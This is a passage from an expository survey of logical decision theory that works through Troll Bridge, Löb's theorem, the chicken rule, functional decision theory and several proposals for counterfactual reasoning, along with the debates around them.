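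4. PA has now proved a contradiction. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves T, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T, and the agent stays off the bridge. Demski originally argued directly from the two payoffs to the inconsistency, and readers filled in step 3.

Demski doesn't object to the decision not to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong. He would expect the agent to be unsure.

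Demski compares Troll Bridge to the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. There, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so an agent that conditions on smoking expects cancer and abstains. The damage example has the same structure. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion. Demski thinks Troll Bridge is a better test of evidential reasoning than the Smoking Lesion, whose usual set-up he finds unsatisfying.

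Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as its default action. The earlier results support him, because an agent's payoff in Eisenstat's universe depends on the order in which it considers its actions. But Demski replied that it is worrying if an agent is sensible only with the right default, and that one can adapt the troll to a different agent, much as a small change to Eisenstat's universe made both orders fail.

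### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that can take a calculated risk has less excuse for staying off the bridge. Demski's probabilistic version assumes that the agent gives probability 0 to anything that logic refutes, and so probability 1 to anything it proves. The agent follows three rules:

1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is 0, don't cross.
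3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if there is a tie.

The first two rules restate the chicken rule in terms of probability. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose again that T is provable and that the agent crosses. T makes the expected utility of crossing −10, which is less than 0, so the agent can't have crossed because of the third rule. It must have crossed because of the first, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if T is provable, T is true, and by Löb's theorem T is provable. The agent is therefore certain that crossing would yield −10, so it doesn't cross.

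The size of the loss barely matters. Suppose the agent loses only 0.000001 in an explosion. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. The agent in this problem still refuses, because it gives the explosion a probability of 1 if it crosses. It never considers how likely its logic is to be inconsistent. If its logic is sound, the first rule never takes effect, and a program that simply crossed would get 10.

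If the agent crosses when there is a tie, a troll that also punishes crossing because of a tie produces the same result.

### A troll that punishes exploration

Demski argues that an agent can't solve the problem by trying the bridge at random, because acting at random is another bad reason to cross. The matching troll therefore blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by exploring. Demski connects exploration to the chicken rule by extending the rule from actions of probability 0 to any action whose probability is below some small number ε. The agent's own probabilities then determine when it departs from its usual choice, much as an outside source of randomness does for an exploring agent.

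The argument then works much as before. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it will cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make that conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Demski says that an exploring agent with a logical inductor also fails, though he leaves out the proof. Such an agent might cross successfully for a long time, collect 10 in each round and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. Its past successes don't contradict the proof, which is only about later rounds. In an early round, a proof of T wouldn't have kept the agent off the bridge, because the agent hadn't found it yet.

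*Musings on Exploration* argues that this version is unfair. Almost every method for balancing exploration against reward has some feature that a troll could punish. Randomised trials are also one of the main ways to learn what causes what, so we shouldn't expect an agent to do well in a world that punishes them.

The objection is reasonable when the troll punishes exploration that really happens. Demski accepts something similar for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards without reasoning logically. If exploration is always punished, an agent that starts with a low opinion of crossing may never learn to cross, but one with a high enough opinion crosses every time and gets 10. In a follow-up, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he uses this difference to test whether a problem is a real Troll Bridge. A real one stops the agent whatever it believed at the start, yet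 still leaves the impression that the agent could simply have crossed. The version with the chicken rule passes this test. The unfairness objection is also weaker there, because the troll punishes only something that never happens if the agent's logic is sound.

### Whether limited reasoners escape

Real agents don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins by objecting that the dominant theories of rational choice assume they do. Demski thinks dropping this assumption wouldn't solve Troll Bridge, because the problem still arises if the agent accepts proofs it has seen and eventually sees the Löbian one.

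A reader objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, the agent might cross because it hasn't found the proof. If it means that the agent's own limited search finds a proof, the reader argued, that search can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski answered that there are versions of the theorem for bounded searches, and pointed to work by Andrew Critch. He conceded that these versions need extra assumptions, since a bounded search might miss the proof. The problem therefore carries over to some limited reasoners, but his reply doesn't show that it carries over to all.

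Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid Löb's theorem either. A comment under *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that the theorem fails if "φ is provable" is replaced by "φ has probability at least 0.95". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem makes this difficult for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but Armstrong had similarly noted that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. The paper builds on that point and sketches positive results for several versions of UDT. But the agent in the probabilistic Troll Bridge gives probability 1 to whatever it proves, so Löb's theorem still applies to its proofs.

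For logical inductors, the result depends on how market prices respond to a proof. *Passing Troll Bridge* uses a version in which a safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying put 0.5. If prices jump to certainty as soon as a statement is proved, the agent probably learns not to cross. The original inductor seems to have the same problem, because traders can buy unlimited shares in a proved statement. A proof that crossing is bad would then make the agent believe it and stay off the bridge, which is the step Löb's theorem needs.

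The post therefore limits how many shares a trader can buy at once. It also adds a rich trader, the "enforcer", which buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and will spend all its money if necessary to keep the price above 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing looks better than the sure 0.5. Anyone who bets against the enforcer sells it shares for at most 51 cents each. Those shares pay $1 unless the agent was exploring, so the seller loses money on average. A proof no longer guarantees belief, so the Löbian argument fails and the agent seems to keep crossing.

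This result is incomplete because it relies on an unproved claim that gamblers who lose on average will almost never overtake a much richer opponent. It also assumes that news about explosions doesn't arrive faster than news about safe crossings. With the limit on trades, the market isn't strictly a logical inductor, although according to the post, every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for it. The author calls the solution hacky, and the enforcer works only because the designer has decided in advance that crossing is good.

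Demski has a more general worry about agents that avoid the problem by following logic loosely. Tying an agent's beliefs more closely to its proofs usually improves the beliefs, but here it would make the agent's decisions much worse. Nothing in the theory of belief explains why the agent should follow logic more loosely in this one case.

### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane when put another way: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up.

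Demski agreed that this isn't obviously irrational, but he compared it to a bad way of thinking about chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She treats the move as evidence about her ability before working out what it would achieve.

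The reader replied that such evidence can be relevant. If a player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were poor, she should be wary of a plan that needs precise play. Demski conceded this but still objected to circular reasoning, in which a move looks poor only because the player expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks poor.

He was less sure that the proof-based agent's reasoning is circular in this way. That agent never takes an unproved risk and can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it has an independent reason to suspect that something is wrong if it crosses. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it is supposed to take good risks. Even if it had some reason to suspect a fault in its logic, that wouldn't make an explosion certain.

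Demski also complained that the agent reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. A defender of the agent replied that anything could do this. For example, a ball that stopped and kept rolling at the same moment would make PA inconsistent too, and the defender argued that an agent that can't prove PA consistent can't rule this out. Demski answered that PA does rule out such a ball, because it proves that no statement is both true and false. PA can't prove the separate claim that it has no proof of a contradiction. He didn't find controlling PA's consistency absurd in itself, but he objected to the certainty of an explosion and to the poor results of thinking this way. In another comment, he wrote that his verdict on proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it has this control.

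Another reader distinguished the agent's point of view from an observer's. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent shouldn't use that inference when deciding whether to cross, because its consistency affects its action but its action doesn't affect its consistency. Demski agreed. This reading seems the best account of the disagreement, since it accepts the proof of T and rejects only its use as a guide to action. It also matches Eisenstat's diagnosis of his original example.

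This account leaves open what the agent should use instead. One reader proposed an agent that stops thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. Dropping the chicken rule wouldn't help either, because ordinary spurious proofs would return, and he considers those much more common.

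In his 2021 follow-up, he suggests giving the agent two estimates for each action. One is the usual conditional expectation. The other is a separate estimate of what the action would bring. The agent uses this second estimate to make decisions and corrects it by experience whenever it takes the action. Suppose the separate estimate for crossing is 10 and PA proves T. The conditional expectation drops to −10, but the separate estimate can stay at 10, so the agent still crosses because crossing looks like a good idea. The troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. A proof of T would therefore not make T true, and the Löbian argument can't begin. Without a proof of T, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, so the two estimates disagree only in a situation that never occurs.

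Demski wants the two estimates to agree in practice because he argues that someone can offer any agent whose estimates differ a series of bets that guarantees it a loss. A troll could still blow up the bridge whenever the agent ignores a proof that crossing is bad. Demski replies that such a troll would punish any agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do already refuse to cross, so not crossing that bridge would be right. He hadn't yet constructed such an agent, and the proposal doesn't specify how it would form the separate estimates for actions it has never tried.

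## Intervening on the agent instead of conditioning

An agent that conditions on an action also updates its beliefs about what caused the action. An intervention cuts the action's links to its causes, which gives the right answer in the damage example. But an agent that intervenes on its physical act also cuts the link between the act and a prediction of it, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. UDT needs an intervention that leaves the prediction connected to the choice.

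### Setting the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent intervene on the output of the mathematical function it computes. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and changing the colour of one would not change the colour of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the answers' dependence on a shared function "subjunctive dependence". An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) preserves such dependences, including ordinary causal ones, and drops mere correlations.

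The agent needs a probability distribution and a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. One node of the graph stands for the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent sets this node to each action in turn, follows the arrows outwards and recomputes whatever it reaches. It then takes the action a that maximises

E[ U | do(A() = a) ],

where "do" is Judea Pearl's operator for interventions in causal graphs.

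Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. The act and the prediction both depend on the function's output. If the agent sets the output to "one box", the big box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it sets the output to "both", the expected payoff is $11,000.

The graph also distinguishes damage from prediction, which probabilities alone couldn't do. Damage isn't downstream of the function's output, so setting the output doesn't change the probability of damage, and the agent takes action 1. If the loss is instead a fine imposed by a reliable predictor, the fine is downstream of the output, so action 1 scores −90 and action 2 scores 5.

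An intervention is well defined even for an action of probability zero, so the agent needs neither exploration nor a chicken rule. An FDT agent can be almost certain that it will take one box, and therefore that the box is full, and still decline the second box. When it considers taking both, it imagines its function returning "both", in which case the predictor would have predicted this and left the box empty.

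FDT handles observations similarly. The agent uses what it sees to choose which node to set, instead of conditioning on it. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, an agent that sees a full box sets the node for "my output when I see a full box". The predictor decided whether to fill the box by working out that output, so if the agent sets it to "take both boxes", the box is probably empty in the imagined case. Garrabrant's preferred way of conditioning on conditionals couldn't give this result, because it never let a choice affect an earlier observation. In FDT, an observation changes if the graph makes it depend on the agent's function, and otherwise stays the same.

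### Drawing the graph

This assumes that someone has drawn the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would take any logical sentence and return the agent's beliefs about a world where that sentence is true. Nobody knows how to define one, so they make the graph an input to the theory. They say that working out the dependencies in such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they don't know whether Pearl's framework can solve it satisfactorily.

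Soares and Fallenstein had considered a graphical version of UDT two years earlier and identified two obstacles. The first is that the agent has to find its own algorithm in its surroundings. A copy might be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised, and a partial copy is even harder to find. Their example is an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent whose graph has no arrow from its algorithm to the opponent treats the opponent's action as fixed and defects.

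Even an agent that has found every copy needs to know how a change at one logical node affects the others. The change clearly affects an opponent that runs the agent's code, but it is less clear what it does to an algorithm that merely correlates with the agent's, or to another agent that relies on a rough model of the first.

In Fallenstein's problem, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. Suppose the agent, A, is an ordinary program that halts, so PA can prove what it returns. The graph needs a node for A's output, a node for the statement "PA proves A ≠ 1" and a node for the payoff.

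Without an arrow from the output to the statement about PA, the agent gives that statement a fixed probability q. Action 1 then scores 10(1 − q), and the agent takes action 2 if q is above ½. An agent that expects to take action 2 will think PA very likely proves A ≠ 1, so it takes action 2, and PA does then prove A ≠ 1. An agent that expects to take action 1 takes it and gets 10. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

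With the arrow, action 1 scores 10, which is the right answer for UDT if a proof about the agent's action counts as a prediction. But the arrow is hard to justify by any general rule. Suppose A runs for a million steps and returns 2. Writing out those steps gives a PA proof that A ≠ 1. If the agent sets the output to 1 and leaves the steps alone, the proof still exists. To remove the proof, it also has to change at least one of the steps, and the graph doesn't determine which.

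Eisenstat's universe needs a different treatment. In it, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent should hold PA's consistency fixed when it sets its output, so that action 1 scores 10 times the probability that PA is consistent. Intuitively, the graph should have an arrow to "PA proves A ≠ 1" and none to "PA proves 0 = 1". But both are statements about what PA proves, and no one has a method for drawing graphs that gives this result.

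Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is limited, because nobody knows whether that conjecture is true, while an agent may know what its program returns. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that an FDT agent only has to reason about how predictions of its own function would change, which may be easier than reasoning about impossible suppositions in general. People reason about such changes fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

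Proof search had seemed to make this unnecessary, because a proof about U would locate the agent wherever it was. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, another proposal for FDT, goes back to reasoning from the supposition "I do action s". It adds a clause, much like the chicken rule, that can force the agent to take a foolish action. This prevents the agent from ruling out the supposition before it has finished deciding, but as the earlier problems showed, it doesn't ensure that what follows from the supposition is a consequence of the action.

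### Putting another program in the agent's place

One can avoid impossible suppositions by changing the program. Even if "A returns 1" is false, a program that always returns 1 exists, and one can work out what U would do with that program in place of A.

Hickman's *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* builds an agent this way. The universe, U, takes an agent as its input. The operator CounterfactuallyDoing takes an agent, a situation and a choice, and returns a new agent that makes that choice in that situation and otherwise behaves as before. In the 5-and-10 problem, the original agent looks for proofs of what U returns given each modified agent. The modified agents are practically constant programs, so the proofs are very simple. Proving that the original agent takes the five has no bearing on what U returns for a program that takes the ten, so the Löbian argument never starts.

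Hickman also describes a game in which the player makes two choices and wins a prize only if they match. Suppose the prize is 5 for choosing five twice and 10 for choosing ten twice. To evaluate five as the first choice, the agent considers a program that takes five first and then decides as the agent would. The program can read its own modified code, so at the second choice it works out that only another five will match. The agent can therefore compare a prize of 5 with a prize of 10 and choose ten first. Hickman expects any reasonable proof search to behave sensibly here, though he hadn't checked the proposal in a theorem prover.

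A commenter agreed that the method solves the 5-and-10 problem but called it basically causal decision theory, with an operator that is basically Pearl's "do". The commenter therefore doubted that it would work on the harder problems that people had invented proof-based UDT to solve. Hickman answered that he had only wanted to get the easiest decisions right, and that an extension might be able to express UDT.

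Whether the method amounts to causal decision theory depends on how the programmer writes the universe program U. In Newcomb's problem, if U runs its input program to compute both the prediction and the act, replacing that input changes both, and the agent takes one box. If U uses the input only for the act and the predictor has its own copy of A, the replacement doesn't change the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. So the programmer has to find every copy of A, as the graph also required.

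A predictor that reads source code raises a further problem, which Hickman acknowledges in an update. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. The agent considers replacing itself with something that always cooperates or something that always defects. Neither replacement responds to the opponent, so the opponent defects against both. Cooperating would then get the agent 0 and defecting would get it 1, so it defects and misses the 2 that each player could get from mutual cooperation. Hickman accepts this result, holding that an agent shouldn't distinguish between reliably making a choice and having committed to it in advance. The result is a real drawback for UDT, which was meant to let agents cooperate by reading each other's code.

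Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar shortcut. They consider an agent that imagines using various other decision functions and copies whichever does best. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the agent's actual function, so the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts this function expects it to behave like the substitute. The agent is again supposing that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return.

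*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* accepts that the replacement has to apply to the predictors too. It proposes finding a function that resembles the agent's own but returns the other action, and substituting it into every process linked to the agent. This describes a world that could have existed, whereas a causal reasoner who normally defects imagines being a defector right up to the decision and then "magically" cooperating. If the agent knows too much for more than one such world to be possible, it has to forget something. In the 5-and-10 problem, it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p. The expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the ten.

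On this account, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten what it will do. The account is attractive because it explains why too much self-knowledge interferes with choosing. But it doesn't specify how closely the new function must resemble the old one, and it still assumes that we can identify the linked processes.

In Fallenstein's problem, replacement gives the right answer if it also changes the name "A" inside the statement "PA proves A ≠ 1", because a program that always returns 1 then gets 10. If U still checks for proofs about the original agent, and PA can prove that this agent takes action 2, then action 1 appears to yield 0.

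Even with a thorough replacement, an agent that relies on proofs in PA can't prove what the program that always returns 1 gets, so it finds a value of 5 for action 2 and no value for action 1. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that action 1 gets 10, whichever action it considers first. Someone could rewrite the problem to refer to PA+1, but this agent would then lack an answer rather than be certain of a wrong one, as modal UDT was.

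Replacement answers Fallenstein's physical question, which is about a different program in the agent's place, but not the logical question, which is about the agent's own program. An agent that decides by replacement has to treat these as the same question, although the evil problems showed that their answers can differ.

### Denying that there is a fact to find

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor (2020) questions whether an agent needs impossible suppositions. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and finds that it outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have done Y, but a world where the same code outputs Y is contradictory. Taylor doubts that any theory of such worlds could succeed, because reasoning about them eventually reaches the contradiction.

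Taylor's first alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. The robot was merely uncertain about what it would do, and during that time it could use implications such as "if I do Y, I get 5" to choose. Once it knows that it did X, every implication that starts from Y is trivially true and therefore useless. Taylor points out that proof-based UDT already works like this.

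The view doesn't require a graph or a replacement program. Its drawback is a kind of relativism, since an action can be open from one point of view and settled from another. An observer with more computing power than the agent may already know what the agent will do, and the two would then disagree about which implications are informative. This makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice.

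Nonrealism doesn't help with Fallenstein's problem either. Modal UDT's implications give 0 for action 1, and a nonrealist has no further fact to correct them with. She can observe that other programs take action 1 and get 10, but she can't conclude that modal UDT would also have got 10.

An agent of this kind can also become sure of its action too early and then act on a spurious implication. In the comments, Demski raised Troll Bridge as an objection to deciding by implications. Taylor agreed that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that play chicken, and thought that counterfactual nonrealism probably requires playing chicken.

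Demski suggested that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of implications. The usual definition, P(X and Y) / P(Y), wouldn't help, because a proof that crossing leads to an explosion fixes the ratio. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic, so that it doesn't have to equal this ratio, an idea he associates with the philosopher Alan Hájek. He claimed that an agent that does this could solve both the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge, but he didn't construct one.

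Demski and Taylor also disagreed about whether an updateless agent can avoid counterfactuals. Such an agent treats itself as a function from observations to actions. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin has landed tails, there is still a fact about whether this function pays on heads. Demski argued that a strict nonrealist shouldn't accept such facts, because they concern something that didn't happen. Taylor replied that what a program returns for a given input is an ordinary logical fact, and that she only wanted to avoid suppositions that contradict logic.

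### Letting the source code depend on the policy

Taylor came to prefer her second alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. One program can't produce two policies. So if the robot had followed a policy of doing Y on seeing code "A", its code would have been different, perhaps "B", and it would never have seen "A". The imagined world contains no contradiction. Taylor thinks the robot went wrong by assuming that what it sees can depend only on what it did earlier.

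A spurious proof doesn't harm such an agent. The proof shows that code A outputs X, but an agent that imagines doing Y also imagines having different code, so the proof doesn't apply to the imagined case. Taylor concludes that this approach doesn't need the chicken rule.

Intervening on the agent gives a clear answer in Fallenstein's problem, provided that the universe refers to whatever code the agent has. Every program that takes action 1 gets 10, so it doesn't matter which one the agent imagines. In other problems the choice of program might matter, and Taylor admits that the approach doesn't determine which one to use.

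Demski objected that the approach only moves the difficulty further back. If the code had been different, the programmers must have written something different for some reason. Taylor accepted that the imagined change runs backwards in time until it reaches a different random event, different starting conditions or even different laws of physics. But she thought a consistent theory of such changes was more likely to succeed than a theory of contradictory worlds.

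But the worlds that would have produced different code may also differ in ways that affect the payoff. Demski imagines an agent that faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly, where going left always pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a program that still goes right after a lifetime of evidence against it. Such programs may be most common in worlds where this problem hardly ever occurs and going right usually pays 100. The agent would then go right, although going right pays only 5 in its own world.

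Demski suspects that the mistake could persist. Some programs have a built-in exception: after at least N turns, go right if you have gone right at most 1/N of the time. If about a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are extremely rich, then by around N = 10 some exception will come with a very attractive world. The agent then goes right whenever its share of right turns falls to about a tenth, so it never learns to go left more than 90% of the time. Demski admits that this argument plays "fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

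Taylor replied that a perfect optimiser that goes right is even stranger to imagine, and that if the agent went right, it would be more reasonable to conclude that it wasn't a perfect optimiser. She compared the case to the Smoking Lesion and expected her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. Demski found the approach more plausible afterwards but still thought his problem would defeat it.

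The damage example supports his concern. Suppose a fault at the factory costs the agent 100 and also tends to produce programs that return 1, with the same probabilities as before. If the agent had returned 1, its code would have been different, and a fault would be the most likely explanation. Action 1 then scores −89 again. Policy-dependent source code removes the contradiction but can bring back the spurious correlation, because the agent's origins are inferred from its action.

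A commenter proposed imagining code identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this is one form of policy-dependent source code. It is essentially Hickman's operator, and it avoids inventing a new history for the agent. But another program can detect the special case, and Taylor notes that a troll could punish this "stupid" way of changing code. The edited agent looks like one that didn't reason its way to the action. A more natural edit would require giving the agent a different past.

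### Estimates constrained only by coherence

Yudkowsky and Soares, Hickman and Taylor all describe a procedure for constructing the imagined case. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives up the search for a single correct procedure. He compares counterfactual beliefs to ordinary probabilities. Probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how likely anyone should think rain is. Counterfactual beliefs might likewise be subjective, with theory supplying only the rules that make them coherent.

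The main rule in his weakest version is that if C(X | Y) holds and Y is true, then X must be true, where C(X | Y) means "if Y were the case, X would be the case". An agent can therefore test its belief about what an action would lead to by taking that action. The agent has no chicken rule and doesn't explore at random, though it may try an action when it expects the value of what it learns to outweigh what it loses by trying it.

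In Fallenstein's problem, the rule permits the right answer, but coherence alone doesn't prevent the mistake. An agent that believes action 1 would yield 10 takes it and gets 10, but an agent that believes action 1 would yield 0 takes action 2 and never tests the belief, without breaking any rule. If that agent faced the problem repeatedly and cared enough about later rounds, it might try action 1 for the information and discover that it yields 10.

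Demski rejects the weakest version because it also permits taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He wants further rules that make counterfactual estimates agree with conditional expectations in the long run, to avoid the guaranteed betting losses described earlier. These rules would still let the two differ in the hypothetical case where a proof shows that an action is bad.

Such rules are hard to find, as his repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The agent's estimates come from a betting market between two hypotheses. Under the physical hypothesis, the contents of the big box don't depend on the agent's choice, while under the logical hypothesis, the big box holds $10 exactly when the agent takes it alone. Suppose the market initially assigns equal probability to the agent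 taking only the big box and taking both, and the agent then takes only the big box.

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis, before the choice | 5 | 6 |
| Logical hypothesis, before the choice | 10 | 1 |
| Physical hypothesis, after the agent gets 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Logical hypothesis, after the agent gets 10 | 10 | 1 |

The supporters of the logical hypothesis correctly predicted the payoff, but they also bet that taking both would have paid 1, and nothing ever settles that bet. If most of the market's money backs the physical hypothesis, the price of taking both moves to 11 and can stay there, so the logical hypothesis's supporters probably lose the money they bet on it. One commenter argued that the price could just as well settle near 1, in which case they would gain. Demski wasn't sure who was right and said he would welcome a price near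 1.

Conditional bets would avoid the problem, because a bet conditional on taking both boxes is refunded if the agent takes only one. Demski would like such bets to have prices that don't automatically follow proofs, but he expects an agent using them would most likely need the chicken rule again. He thinks the agent could still cross the troll's bridge, since it might do so because crossing looks good and not because of the rule.

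A reader objected that if the agent works out its counterfactuals in some system X that resembles ordinary logic, the troll can be changed to blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent. The Löbian argument then works inside X just as it did inside PA. Demski replied that the argument fails if X is weak enough, which is why he imposes so few rules. But he agreed that the concern is serious, because an agent that came to trust a PA-like logic in its counterfactual reasoning would be vulnerable again. He said he aimed to make crossing permissible for a rational agent, a weaker goal than showing that refusing to cross is irrational.

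Another commenter later reported a theory that passes Troll Bridge, cooperates with copies and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but then added that the Newcomb result depends on how one formalises the problem. Demski's own proposal is also still a plan, and he leaves open which axioms to add and what such agents can learn.

### Whether an agent needs the counterfactuals at all

In the comments on Demski's post, a developer of infra-Bayesianism questioned the post's underlying standards. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. Its guarantees concern reward. If the world satisfies one of these hypotheses, then under suitable conditions the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

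The commenter asked why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if those trades never come up in the agent's environment. On this view, standards for belief should follow from what helps an agent get what it wants. Demski's case for making counterfactual estimates match conditional expectations rests on hypothetical bets, so the objection weakens it. Demski accepted that this is a weakness of betting arguments but thought they had been too productive to dismiss.

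The commenter also asked for a problem that an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't assign probability 1 to whatever it can prove. Demski didn't claim to have one. He thought it plausible that such agents would handle Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge, but said this wouldn't explain how an agent that does reason logically should think about crossing. The commenter suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic but didn't predict the result.

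If an agent faces Fallenstein's problem many times, a guarantee about reward could make a theory of counterfactuals unnecessary. An agent with the partial hypothesis "action 1 always yields at least 10" could learn to take action 1 without deciding what PA would have proved in rounds where it took action 2. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and only if no early mistake is irreversible. It doesn't help an agent that faces the problem once and has access to its own source code and the universe's.
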